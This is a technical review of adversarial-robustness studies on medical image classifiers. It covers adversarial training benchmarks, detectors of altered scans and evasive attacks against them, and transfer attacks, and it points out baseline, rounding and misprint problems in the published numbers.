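The benchmark's networks have to beat a model that always gives the most common diagnosis, like the "no fracture" model in the wrist example. Messidor has 546 images labelled grade 0, 153 grade 1, 247 grade 2 and 254 grade 3. If the binary task separates healthy eyes from diseased ones, always answering "diseased" is right for 654 of the 1,200 images, or 54.5%. MART's clean accuracy is 55.0%, only half a point higher. If the task instead separates grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 and 3, as some studies of this database do, always giving the more common answer scores 58.3%, which is higher than MART. These proportions may differ by a few points in the 240 test images, which are a random sample.

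MART's results under attack fit the same pattern. It classifies 132 images correctly without an attack, 131 at 1/255 and 2/255, 126 at 4/255 and 118 at 8/255. On PGD images transferred from MobileNetV2, the count rises to 134 at 8/255. A network that answers "diseased" for nearly every eye would give similar results, and it would seem robust because it ignored most of the image. Accuracy alone cannot prove that MART's network does this, but a count of the healthy eyes it recognised would show whether it does.

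The skin results have the same problem. The 750 images outside the ISIC training set contain 471 nevi, 147 melanomas and 132 keratoses, so always answering "nevus" scores 62.8%. The standard ResNet-18 scores 60.0% on the multi-class task and 64.9% on the binary task. If the binary task separates nevi from everything else, the network scores 2.1 points above a constant "nevus" answer. If it separates melanoma from everything else, the network scores 15.5 points below a constant "not melanoma" answer, which scores 80.4%.

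Under AutoAttack at 8/255, no network in the benchmark is more accurate than always giving the same answer, on either dataset. The best multi-class result on the eye images, HAT's 43.9% on Wide-ResNet, comes closest, since always answering "grade 0" scores 45.5%. The attacked networks may still be useful, because a model that finds half the melanomas is more useful than one that finds none, even if its accuracy is lower. But the percentages in the benchmark don't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

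### Two checks on the printed numbers

A reader can check some published accuracies without any code. On 240 images, each image accounts for 0.417 percentage points, so the accuracy from a single run must be a multiple of that. PGD-AT's 42.1% corresponds to 101 images. MPAdvT's 42.7% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images, since 102 would give 42.5% and 103 would give 42.9%. Its clean accuracy of 59.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images either.

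In the ResNet-18 results on the eye images, these failures are concentrated in MPAdvT. Each kind of training has 34 accuracies across clean images, FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack. For MPAdvT, 19 of the 34 match no whole number of images, even with generous rounding, compared with 4 of 170 for standard training and the other four methods together. Some accuracies under the SMA attack are also impossible, as are several for Wide-ResNet. An earlier version of the survey included neither MPAdvT nor SMA, so the later additions seem to come from a different procedure. Averaging is the most innocent explanation, because an average over five runs could produce any value to one decimal place. Dong and colleagues say that their training times are averages over 10 runs, but they describe no averaging of accuracies. If they did average the newer results, the table compares means for MPAdvT with single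 runs for the other methods. Averaging would hardly shrink the interval of 6 points, because every run used the same 240 images.

The other check is that true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every change permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255. For HAT on the multi-class skin task, however, the preprint gives 12.9% under SMA at 4/255 and 14.3% at 8/255. The 4/255 figure is the odd one, because AutoAttack left the same network with 32.8% at that budget, and elsewhere on the two datasets SMA and AutoAttack differ by less than six points. A misprint for 32.9% would explain both the rise and the gap, and 32.9% also matches a whole number of images, 247 of 750. Anyone using the figure should first check it against the journal's table.

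Accuracy that rises with the attack budget is sometimes the result of a weak attack rather than a misprint. On the multi-class eye task, the standard network kept 9.2% accuracy against FGSM at 4/255 and 20.4% at 8/255. With a large budget, FGSM's single step can jump over adversarial examples that lie closer to the original image. PGD and AutoAttack showed that the true robust accuracy at 8/255 is close to zero. Checking for such a rise is similar to looking for the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed.

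### What a rerun would need

Dong and colleagues say in their abstract that the code is available on GitHub. To reproduce the 42.1% from it, another laboratory would need the trained weights, the attack settings, the rule that turns four grades into two answers, and either the list of the 960 training photographs or the random seed that selected them. Dong and colleagues report that they chose the photographs at random, but their article does not list them. A laboratory that made a new random split would test on different images and would have to accept any result between about 36% and 48% as agreement.

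A complete repository would also resolve most of the doubts above. With the weights, readers could get a prediction for each image, run the paired test, count the healthy eyes that MART recognised and find the number of runs behind each MPAdvT figure. Repeating the training is also feasible. At the published training times, five runs of all five methods on both datasets would take about 86 hours on one graphics processor of the kind that Dong's group used, and AutoAttack takes 12 to 25 minutes per network.

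### Balanced accuracy on small biomedical images

A later study, *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. This prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. A model that always answers "diseased" gets every diseased eye right and every healthy eye wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however many diseased eyes the test set contains. With nine classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 11%.

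The benchmark uses five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small biomedical images in a standard format with fixed training and test sets. A moderately sized network, WRN-16-8, was trained with TRADES at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Dataset | Constant answer | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue under a microscope) | 11.1 | 76.08 | 57.45 |
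| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 50.0 | 83.68 | 73.85 |
| OctMNIST (scans of the retina) | 25.0 | 72.60 | 59.00 |
| OrganSMNIST (CT slices of organs) | 9.1 | 73.71 | 67.88 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 50.0 | 74.75 | 64.79 |

Under attack, every network still scores well above what it would get by always giving the same answer, so these networks learned features that survive the attack. The test sets are fixed, so another laboratory can use exactly the same images. Because the test sets differ in size, the margin of error is roughly one percentage point for PathMNIST, which has 7,180 test images, and eight for BreastMNIST, which has 156.

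Mouton and colleagues mainly wanted to find out why robustness reduces accuracy. They distinguished robust features, patterns that still indicate the right class after a small perturbation, from nonrobust features, which predict the class well but can be switched to another class by a tiny perturbation. To find out whether medical images contain useful nonrobust features, they borrowed an experiment that earlier researchers had run on everyday photographs. They trained a standard network, took each training image that it classified correctly, picked a class at random and used 100 steps of PGD to make the network classify the image as that class. They then relabeled the image with that class. To a radiologist, the new dataset would look like unaltered images with wrong labels, and the only pattern that matches the labels is the one PGD inserted.

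A new network trained on this dataset reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on PathMNIST and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST when tested on unaltered images with their true labels. Since the visible content of the training images had no connection to their labels, the network must have learned from the nonrobust patterns. Standard training also uses these patterns, while adversarial training discourages their use. On PathMNIST, the standard network scored 88.55% on clean images, 12 points more than the network trained with TRADES. The loss of clean accuracy in the survey by Dong and colleagues could have the same cause, but the low starting accuracies in that survey make this hard to distinguish from ordinary undertraining.

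Nonrobust patterns were also fragile in other ways. On copies of the test images with added noise, blur or changed contrast, the standard network's average fell to 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, compared with 45.78% and 60.90% for the robust networks. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the robust network did not do best. These corruptions are artificial, and Mouton and colleagues say that tests on images from independent sources are still missing.

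Their study has limits that affect comparisons with other results. They shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels, which may erase small lesions, and used only one type of network. A robust accuracy of 57.45% on nine kinds of tissue at 4/255 can't be ranked against 42.1% on two kinds of eye at 8/255, because the tasks and perturbation sizes differ. However, they tried between 12 and 32 combinations of settings for each adversarially trained network and chose among them using separate validation images, which makes an accident like HAT's 1.7% less likely.

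The whole-number check also finds a small error here. Mouton and colleagues write that every network without adversarial training scored at most 0.04% under attack, but they add in a footnote that one of these networks classified a single BreastMNIST image correctly. One image out of 156 adds at least 0.3 percentage points to a two-class balanced accuracy, so the 0.04% limit cannot hold for that network. The error does not affect the conclusions. Other researchers would need the trained networks to correct it, and Mouton and colleagues name no code repository.

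## The claim that attacks on medical images are easy to detect

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the trained network still misreads many attacked ones. A detector instead leaves the diagnostic network unchanged and decides whether each incoming image has been altered. Dong and colleagues treat detection as a classification task separate from diagnosing an altered image correctly. A hospital could send every flagged image to a radiologist. A much-cited study found that attacks on medical images are easy to make but also easy to detect. Later researchers confirmed that ordinary attacks are easy to detect, but found that this does not hold when the attacker expects a detector.

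### Near-perfect scores on three datasets

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained the standard classifier ResNet-50 on three two-class tasks: diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma. They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, CW and BIM, a version of PGD that starts from the original image instead of a random point. At a budget of 1/255, PGD, CW and BIM each reduced every network's accuracy to 0.43% or less.

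By contrast, attacks on everyday photographs often needed perturbations larger than 8/255 in earlier work that the paper cites. The comparison is loose, because that work used targeted attacks on networks with many classes, while a two-class network has only one wrong label. The chest X-ray network is also a poor test case. It had 94.0% clean accuracy but an AUC of 61.3%, not far above chance, so it probably predicted "no finding" for nearly every patient.

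Ma and colleagues trained four detectors on part of the test images and scored them on the remaining 2,129 eye photographs, 1,677 X-rays and 107 skin images, excluding any the network had misclassified. Every detector examines the network's features, the numbers that its inner layers compute from an image. Kernel density measures how closely the features of clean images from the same class surround those of the new image. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the distances from the new image's features to their nearest neighbours grow. The other two detectors are classifiers, one trained on the features as they are and the other on features rounded to coarse levels. The table gives each detector's lowest AUC in percent across the four attacks.

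| Detector | Eye | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100.00 | 99.29 | 100.00 |
| Deep features | 99.97 | 99.97 | 98.65 |
| Rounded features | 98.87 | 87.63 | 86.53 |
| LID | 94.20 | 78.40 | 64.83 |

The abstract's "over 98%" therefore holds for two of the four detectors. Except where a detector scored 100% against every attack, it scored lowest against FGSM, the weakest attack. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often scored below 80% against some of the same attacks.

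Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the others, and reported 100% on all three datasets. These scores are weak evidence that a detector can catch attacks it has never seen, because the detectors were trained and tested on the same images, altered in different ways. On skin images, the detector trained on PGD scored 100% against FGSM, while the one trained on FGSM scored 98.65% on new images. The overlap between training and test images probably explains why the PGD detector scored higher.

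They argue that the scores are high because networks' representations of medical images are simple and cover a small area, so even slight distortions stand out. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the answer supported this. In a photograph of a cat, an attack shifted the most influential region from the ear to the face, but in medical images it shifted from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis.

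They also warned that future attacks might use the diseased region to produce features that no detector could tell from normal ones. They did not try such an attack, although attacks designed to evade detection had already beaten two of their four detectors on everyday images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded ten detectors, including kernel density, with attacks designed for each, and Athalye and colleagues did the same to LID.

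### The same detectors against an attack that expects them

Yao, He and colleagues (2020) ran the missing test in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. They used different public collections, with 3,663 eye photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays of patients with or without pneumonia. Their six detectors were kernel density, LID, the Mahalanobis distance (how far an image's features lie from those of the average clean image), two trained classifiers, and Bayesian uncertainty (how much the network's answer varies when parts of it are switched off at random).

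They attacked a ResNet-50 at 1/256 with ordinary BIM, and then with a version modified to fool the classifier and evade detection at the same time. The table gives the detectors' AUC in percent.

| Detector | Eye, ordinary attack | Eye, evasive attack | Chest, ordinary attack | Chest, evasive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0 | 74.2 | 100 | 73.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 | 6.4 | 100 | 0.0 |
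| LID | 99.8 | 78.3 | 100 | 48.6 |
| Support vector machine | 99.5 | 28.6 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Neural network | 100 | 60.0 | 100 | 31.8 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 58.9 | 37.4 | 49.9 | 26.1 |

Five of the six detectors scored at least 99% against the ordinary attack, so Ma and colleagues' finding held on new images and with new detectors. It did not hold against the evasive attack, which used no larger budget and still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of the eye images and 90.9% of the X-rays. If a hospital accepted false alarms on 10% of clean images, the best detector would catch 40.6% of the evasive eye images and 6.9% of the evasive X-rays.

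An AUC of 0.0 means that the detector rated every altered image as more normal than every clean one. A hospital could respond by also flagging images that look too normal, so an AUC near 50 is worse for the defender than one near zero. The attacker could then adjust the attack again.

An attacker who knew which detector was in use could lower these scores further. Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not the detector, and so had to prepare for all six. An earlier attack aimed only at the kernel density detector reduced its score on the eye images to 51.6%, well below the 74.2% in the table, but left the neural network detector at 95.0%.

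*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) extended the study with 1,486 brain CT scans from one hospital. On these scans, five detectors scored 100% against four ordinary attacks and between 0% and 78% against the evasive versions. The study also compared chest X-rays with the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, using budgets large enough for an attack to work on each (1/256 and 8/256, respectively). Under the evasive attack, four of the five detectors did better on the photographs. The neural network detector, for example, scored 87.3% on the photographs and 31.8% on the X-rays. This reverses the original contrast, in which attacks on medical images were easier to detect.

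Some of the printed numbers need correction. In both papers, each of the five detectors has the same results, to the decimal, for an earlier attack on eye images and a different attack on X-rays, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. The 2023 study also gives one detector an AUC of 8.9%, although it catches 46.7% of altered images at a 10% false-alarm rate. These two figures cannot both be right. The share caught cannot fall as the false-alarm rate rises, so the AUC must be at least 0.9 × 46.7%, or 42%. Neither error affects the main finding, and the code is public, so readers can recompute both results.

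### Why ordinary attacks stand out

Yao and colleagues also explained why ordinary attacks are so visible. Suppose a two-class network computes features z₁, z₂ and so on from an image, and then adds them up with one set of weights for "healthy" (class 0) and another for "diseased" (class 1). For an attacker who wants a healthy image to be read as diseased, the gradient of the loss J for each feature is

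$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

Here p₁ is the probability that the network currently gives to "diseased", and w are the weights. Take a feature with weight 0.2 for "healthy" and 0.7 for "diseased". The gradient is −0.45 when p₁ is 0.1 and −0.05 when p₁ is 0.9. The gradient shrinks but never changes sign, so every step of the attack pushes this feature up. BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so their steps do not get smaller once the diagnosis has changed. They keep pushing the features in the same direction until the features are far from those of any clean image.

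The argument applies to everyday photographs too, but the features of medical images move further. When Yao and colleagues tried to raise the features as much as possible with a budget of 1/256, the average value in a late layer grew more than fivefold for eye images, but by only about 39% for CIFAR-10. This sensitivity makes an attack easier to detect if the attacker makes no effort to hide it, but it also gives an attacker who does make that effort more ways to avoid detection. The detectors had learned to recognise how ordinary attacks behave, which an attacker can change.

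### A noise test for scans and eye photographs

A later preprint makes a new claim of high detection rates. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add faint random noise to an image and compare the network's answer before and after. Noise barely changes the answer for a clean image, but it disrupts the finely tuned changes of an ordinary attack, so the answer swings back towards the correct diagnosis. The detector flags an image if the answer moves by more than

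$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

where t is the set of changes that noise causes in clean images. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.04, for example, the threshold is 0.08, and a scan whose probability of disease jumps from 0.05 to 0.70 is flagged.

The preprint tested three networks on three public collections: 5,856 chest X-rays of children, 3,200 eye photographs and 7,023 brain MRI images. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer. The preprint calls targeted attacks "directional", though with only two classes, every successful attack on a given image produces the same wrong label.

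The detector tested by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska caught an average of 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The 99.8% in the abstract is the best result from 36 combinations of network, dataset and attack, and the worst is 81.7%. They tried five noise levels and don't describe using a separate set of images to choose among them, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic.

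The rates also cover only images that the network read correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This is a reasonable way to measure how many harmful attacks the detector catches, but it makes the headline rate higher than the rate for all attempted attacks. For one network on the chest X-rays, the average rate was 99.1%. In a separate analysis that included failed attacks and used thresholds set by hand, the detector caught 93.8% of the 557 images that the network had read correctly and 86.1% of all 624 test images. The 557 images imply a clean accuracy of 89%, but the preprint gives 94% for its ResNet on this dataset.

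Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among their detector's strengths, arguing that it is hard to make an attack that survives noise. They did not try to make one, yet they criticise the Mahalanobis detector, which theirs outperformed, for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

Earlier work on everyday photographs suggests that such an attack is possible. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) studied a detector that also compares a network's outputs with and without noise. Its developers reported that it caught 99% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against an attack designed for it, the detector caught at most 2.2%, even with a 5% false-alarm rate. Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on those attack images, which raised the detection rate to 62.7%, but a further attack lowered it to 1.7%. Tramèr and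 colleagues tested the original detector using its developers' code and reduced its detection rate to 0%.

That detector's developers had considered an attack that accounts for noise. When Hosseini and colleagues ran it, the detector still caught between 49% and 88% of the altered images at a 5% false-alarm rate, depending on the noise level. An adaptive test can therefore give reassuring results because the attack is weak.

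The 2019 detector worked on photographs with ten classes and used the scores for every class, so its failure does not prove that the 2026 detector would fail. The 2026 preprint cites neither the 2019 detector nor the attacks on it, and it names no code repository. The image collections are public, but another laboratory would have to rebuild the 2026 detector and retrain the networks to test it. If the rebuilt detector failed, the original developers could attribute the failure to errors in the rebuilding.

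A detection score is evidence only about the attacks someone has tried, and released code lets other people try more. Even for the attacks already tried, an average such as 94.8% overstates how well the detector would perform, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best on each image. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring defences against the most effective attack on each image.

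Some developers of medical defences do report an adaptive test. *Medical Aegis* (2021) describes a defence that defeats most adversarial examples on two public datasets, including those from the strongest adaptive attack its developers tried. The adaptive test makes the evidence stronger, but the developers chose the attack themselves, as did the developers of nearly all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

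### An attacker who does not know about the detector

Defenders can reply that many attackers will not adapt their attacks to a detector. Someone who wants to alter a scan for an insurance claim may download a standard attack and run it unchanged. Carlini and Wagner considered attackers unaware of the detector separately, and some detectors did well against them. On handwritten digits, two detectors caught about 98% of the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the same approach caught 70% only with a 40% false alarm rate. Even against unaware attackers, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed.

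The case for detectors is stronger for medical images, where Ma and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly. A detector can also help against an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. In the 2023 study by Yao and colleagues, such an attacker trained a substitute network on the same data and used a perturbation budget of 4/256. On chest X-rays with a ResNet-50, evasion lowered the kernel density detector's score only from 92.6% to 89.4%, and the Mahalanobis detector's score from 95.4% to 85.9%. It also reduced the share of diagnoses the attack changed from 85.8% to 76.4%. The protection depended on the network, however, and with VGG-16 the Mahalanobis score fell from 89.2% to 8.6%.

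This protection also weakens as evasive attacks become public. Researchers can use the code from Yao and colleagues to check detectors, but attackers who could not have developed the method themselves can also run it.

False alarms limit the benefit further if attacks are rare. If one scan in 10,000 has been altered and a detector matches the average rates in the 2026 preprint, then among 100,000 scans it would catch nine or ten of the ten altered ones and flag about 3,000 clean ones. Radiologists would have to recheck all the flagged scans.

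## Two studies of attacks carried from one model to another

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the attacker's substitute model resembles the target, and a hospital cannot know what an attacker will have available. Dong and colleagues used the same small substitute throughout their benchmark, but an earlier study varied the resemblance. A 2026 study ran thousands of transfer attacks, but the way it counted makes its success rates hard to interpret.

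### Three tasks and a choice of substitutes

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who wants the target model to give any wrong answer, can alter images only subtly, and can neither see the model's parameters nor send it queries. They fully specified this threat model and knew of no earlier robustness study in medical imaging that had done so.

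They used three public collections, training networks to find diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral in 88,702 retinal photographs, 14 kinds of finding in 112,120 chest X-rays, and spread of breast cancer in 327,680 small patches of lymph node tissue. After setting test images aside, they split the rest of each collection at random into two halves, with no patient in both. They trained the target networks on the first half, and the substitutes on the first half, the second half, or half of the second half. The test sets held between 10,644 and 32,768 images, so chance in the choice of test images matters far less than it did with Dong's 240 eye photographs.

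The target and substitute models were Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121, two standard convolutional designs. Some started training from random parameters and others from parameters pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Medical imaging groups often use pre-training because it tends to raise accuracy and shorten training. The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, and the score was AUC, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

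### Setting the budget and checking for plain noise

Bortsova and colleagues tried six budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 and chose 0.02, the largest that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. They judged this by comparing a sample of images side by side and computing a similarity index. They did not run a blinded study with medical experts, which they say would be a better test.

The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so a budget of 0.02 is 0.02 × 255/2, or about 2.6 brightness steps out of 255. A laboratory that assumed a range of 0 to 1 would allow 5.1 steps, twice the real budget.

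To check that the attacks did more than degrade the image, they scattered each attack's pixel changes at random over the image, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed its pattern. On the eye photographs, FGSM at 0.02 lowered the average AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the scattered noise lowered it only to 0.85. At 0.06, the scattered noise alone lowered it to 0.73, so part of the damage at that budget is ordinary image corruption.

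FGSM also did more harm than PGD on the eye photographs, where PGD at 0.02 left an AUC of 0.56. PGD is the stronger attack when the attacker has the target's parameters. In a transfer attack, its longer search can fit the altered image too closely to the substitute model, which probably explains why it did less harm here.

### Pre-training made attacks carry over in two tasks out of three

The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both designs. A lower AUC means a more successful attack. The networks in these tests were all trained on the same half of the data.

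| Design of substitute | Target's start | Substitute's start | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Pre-trained | None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same as target | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | Pre-trained | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
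| Same as target | Random | Pre-trained | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Different | Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

When the attacker's substitute and the target were both pre-trained networks of the same design, the attack on the eye task almost completely reversed the target's ranking. When the substitute had instead started from random parameters, the same target still had an AUC of 0.80.

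Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-training brings the two networks' decision boundaries closer together. Pre-trained networks of the same design start from identical parameters, which might be enough to make them alike, but the effect also appeared between different designs, whose parameters cannot match. They therefore suspect that the networks keep some of the features they learned from everyday photographs. This fits the results across tasks. Pre-training raised clean AUC by 0.08 on eye images and 0.03 on X-rays, but did not raise it on lymph node patches, where it also made attacks carry over less well. However, three tasks are limited evidence for a general rule.

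### Different training images weakened most attacks

In the next test, all the networks started from random parameters. The target networks trained on the first half of each collection, and the substitutes trained on different sets of images.

| Substitute | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
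| Same design, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same design, half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An attacker who copies the eye network's design and has its training images reduces its score to 0.44, while one with a different design and fewer, different images reduces it only to 0.80 at the same budget. A paper that reports only one of these figures as the network's resistance to "black-box attacks" therefore omits most of the information needed to interpret it. Bortsova and colleagues found that earlier medical studies had all given the attacker the target's training images.

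For DenseNet-121 on the eye photographs, training the substitute on different images did not weaken the attack, although the article states that it did for both designs. The supplement lists every pair of networks separately. It gives DenseNet-121 an AUC under FGSM of 0.45 with either half of the images, and an AUC under PGD that went from 0.53 to 0.51. The whole rise in the table's average, from 0.44 to 0.56, comes from Inception-v3. When a DenseNet-121 substitute was used to attack Inception-v3 on lymph node patches, the attack grew slightly stronger as the substitute's training images became different and fewer. Bortsova and colleagues appear to have trained one target and one substitute for each condition, so some of these differences may be chance variation in training, which large test sets do not reduce.

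The supplement also lets a reader correct a misprint. One chest X-ray entry lists an AUC of 0.8 as 91% of the clean score of 0.75. An AUC of 0.68 would match that percentage and produce the average of 0.63 printed in the article.

In the last experiment, the targets trained on only a tenth of the first half of the data, as a small hospital's network might, while the attacker had the whole second half. The pre-trained eye network's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the substitute had the same design. Networks that started from random parameters hardly changed. For the eye network, this is weak evidence of protection, because its clean AUC was only 0.61 and it had learned little that an attack could disturb. The lymph node network is more convincing evidence, since it scored 0.81 before the attack and 0.78 after it.

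### Advice that makes claims harder to check

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of products for hospital use consider unusual designs and private training data, and that they not publish the network's architecture, its starting parameters or the names of the public datasets it learned from. They present these measures as an addition to explicit defences, to be used only if accuracy does not suffer much. They want evaluation methods and test data to stay open, but would not advise publishing the attacks and settings a company uses in its own private robustness tests.

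If a product's design were kept secret, as they advise, an outsider could not confirm its robustness figure. Secrecy does protect the product, since their tables show that an uninformed attacker does much worse, but the protection ends when the design leaks. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests for this reason, and a developer could commission one from a trusted tester without publishing the design.

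The measured AUCs are also only upper bounds on the AUC a target model would keep under a transferred attack, because FGSM and PGD, unlike several later attacks, were not designed for transfer.

### 3,500 combinations and a flat curve

Emily Curl's team at the University of Alabama used some of those attacks in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026). The team tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The images came from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings, and from three MedMNIST sets: PathMNIST (nine kinds of tissue), DermaMNIST (seven kinds of skin lesion) and RetinaMNIST (five classes of retinal disease).

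Six of the seven attacks (FGSM, PGD and four related methods) each used one substitute network, and the seventh, an "ensemble" attack, combined the gradients of a whole family of networks. The budgets were 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. Each network served as the substitute for every network in its family, including itself. The attack was white-box when the substitute and target were the same network. Four datasets, five budgets, four convolutional substitutes, four targets and seven attacks give 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 2,240 combinations. The three transformers add 1,260, for a total of 3,500.

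Attacks on transformers carried over more often than attacks on convolutional networks. The ranges below are the averages at the different budgets, in percent.

| Family | White-box success | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1–94.1 | 75.5–79.0 |
| Vision transformers | 99.5–100 | 91.4–92.8 |

Among the convolutional networks, ResNet-50 was the hardest target, at 72.0% to 73.5%, and Inception-v3 the easiest, at 81.2% to 82.4%. Most surprisingly, an attacker allowed to change every pixel by 32 steps did barely better than one allowed 2.

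Curl's team then correlated success with three measures of how much an image had changed. SSIM is a similarity index, PSNR compares the largest possible signal with the noise, and the L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The table gives Pearson's coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits, and Spearman's, which compares rankings.

| Pair of measures | Pearson | Spearman |
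|---|---|---|
| SSIM and PSNR | 0.874 | 0.975 |
| SSIM and L2 | −0.960 | −0.975 |
| PSNR and L2 | −0.917 | −1.000 |
| Success rate and SSIM | −0.108 | −0.065 |
| Success rate and PSNR | −0.042 | −0.033 |
| Success rate and L2 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

The team concluded that success is "decoupled" from image quality and perturbation size, so the success rate alone is not an adequate measure of risk. They recommended that researchers report several measures together.

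Some of these coefficients carry little information. For an image with n pixel values and a brightness range M,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{M\sqrt{n}}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

The team resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so M and n are constant and a larger L2 distance always means a lower PSNR. The −1.000 follows from the formula and would appear for any networks and attacks. The three measures depend only on the altered image, and the 3,500 combinations contain only 4 × 5 × 7 × 7 = 980 sets of altered images, each scored against three or four targets.

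The near-zero coefficients show the same result as the flat curve. The budget largely determines how much an image changes, so if attack success barely changes with the budget, it cannot correlate with image quality either. The study's main finding therefore depends on why the curve is flat.

### What the networks' answers were compared with

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* gives a likely reason in its description of the networks. All seven had ImageNet parameters, and the team evaluated them "without fine-tuning", meaning without any training on medical images. An ImageNet network sorts photographs into 1,000 everyday categories, such as dog breeds, and none of these is a type of bowel tissue.

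The team defines the attack success rate as the percentage of inputs that a network misclassifies after the perturbation, calculates it over the entire test set, and reports no accuracy on unaltered images. The threat model refers to "an input x with label y", which suggests that the team compared the networks' answers with the medical labels. If so, the networks misclassified most images before the attack.

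The networks' error rate depends on a detail that the article omits. If the networks kept their 1,000 outputs, an answer could match one of the nine tissue labels only by a coincidence of numbering, and nearly every image would count as a successful attack. If the team attached a new final layer with nine outputs and random parameters, the networks' answers would be no better than guesses.

Take 900 tissue images, 100 from each of nine classes. A guessing network gets about 100 right and 800 wrong. An attack that changes nothing at all then has a success rate of

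$$\frac{800}{900} \approx 89\%$$

With seven balanced classes the rate would be 86%, and with five it would be 80%. Uneven classes can raise or lower it. For example, a network that always gives the same answer is wrong 95% of the time if that answer is correct for 5% of the images.

The published transfer rates seem to have a high floor. Six of the seven attacks, from single-step FGSM to methods designed for transfer, had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. Attacks of such different strength would probably differ more unless most of the errors counted as successes were there before the attack. In the tests by Bortsova and colleagues, however, a larger budget usually did more harm. Under FGSM, the average AUC on lymph node patches fell from 0.87 to 0.70, 0.56, 0.45, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.33 as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.06. Bortsova and colleagues also used scattered noise as a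 control, which would have exposed a floor by succeeding about as often as the attacks.

The team may instead have compared each answer with the same network's answer to the unaltered image. The rate would then start at zero and measure how easily ImageNet networks switch between everyday categories when shown medical images, which involves no diagnosis. The flat transfer curve would also be harder to explain. "Without fine-tuning" could be a slip in the text, but readers can't tell because the clean accuracies are missing.

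### A success rate that starts at zero

The usual remedy is to count only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x_i') \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

Here f is the target network, x the original image, x′ the altered one, and y the correct label. For the guessing network the denominator is 100. An attack that changes nothing makes none of those 100 answers wrong, so its success rate is 0%.

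Let c be the clean accuracy and r the robust accuracy, the share of all images that the network gets right both before and after the attack. If the attacker leaves already misread images alone, the success rate is (c − r)/c, whereas counting every wrong answer gives 1 − r. The difference between them is

$$(1 - r) - \frac{c - r}{c} = \frac{r(1-c)}{c}$$

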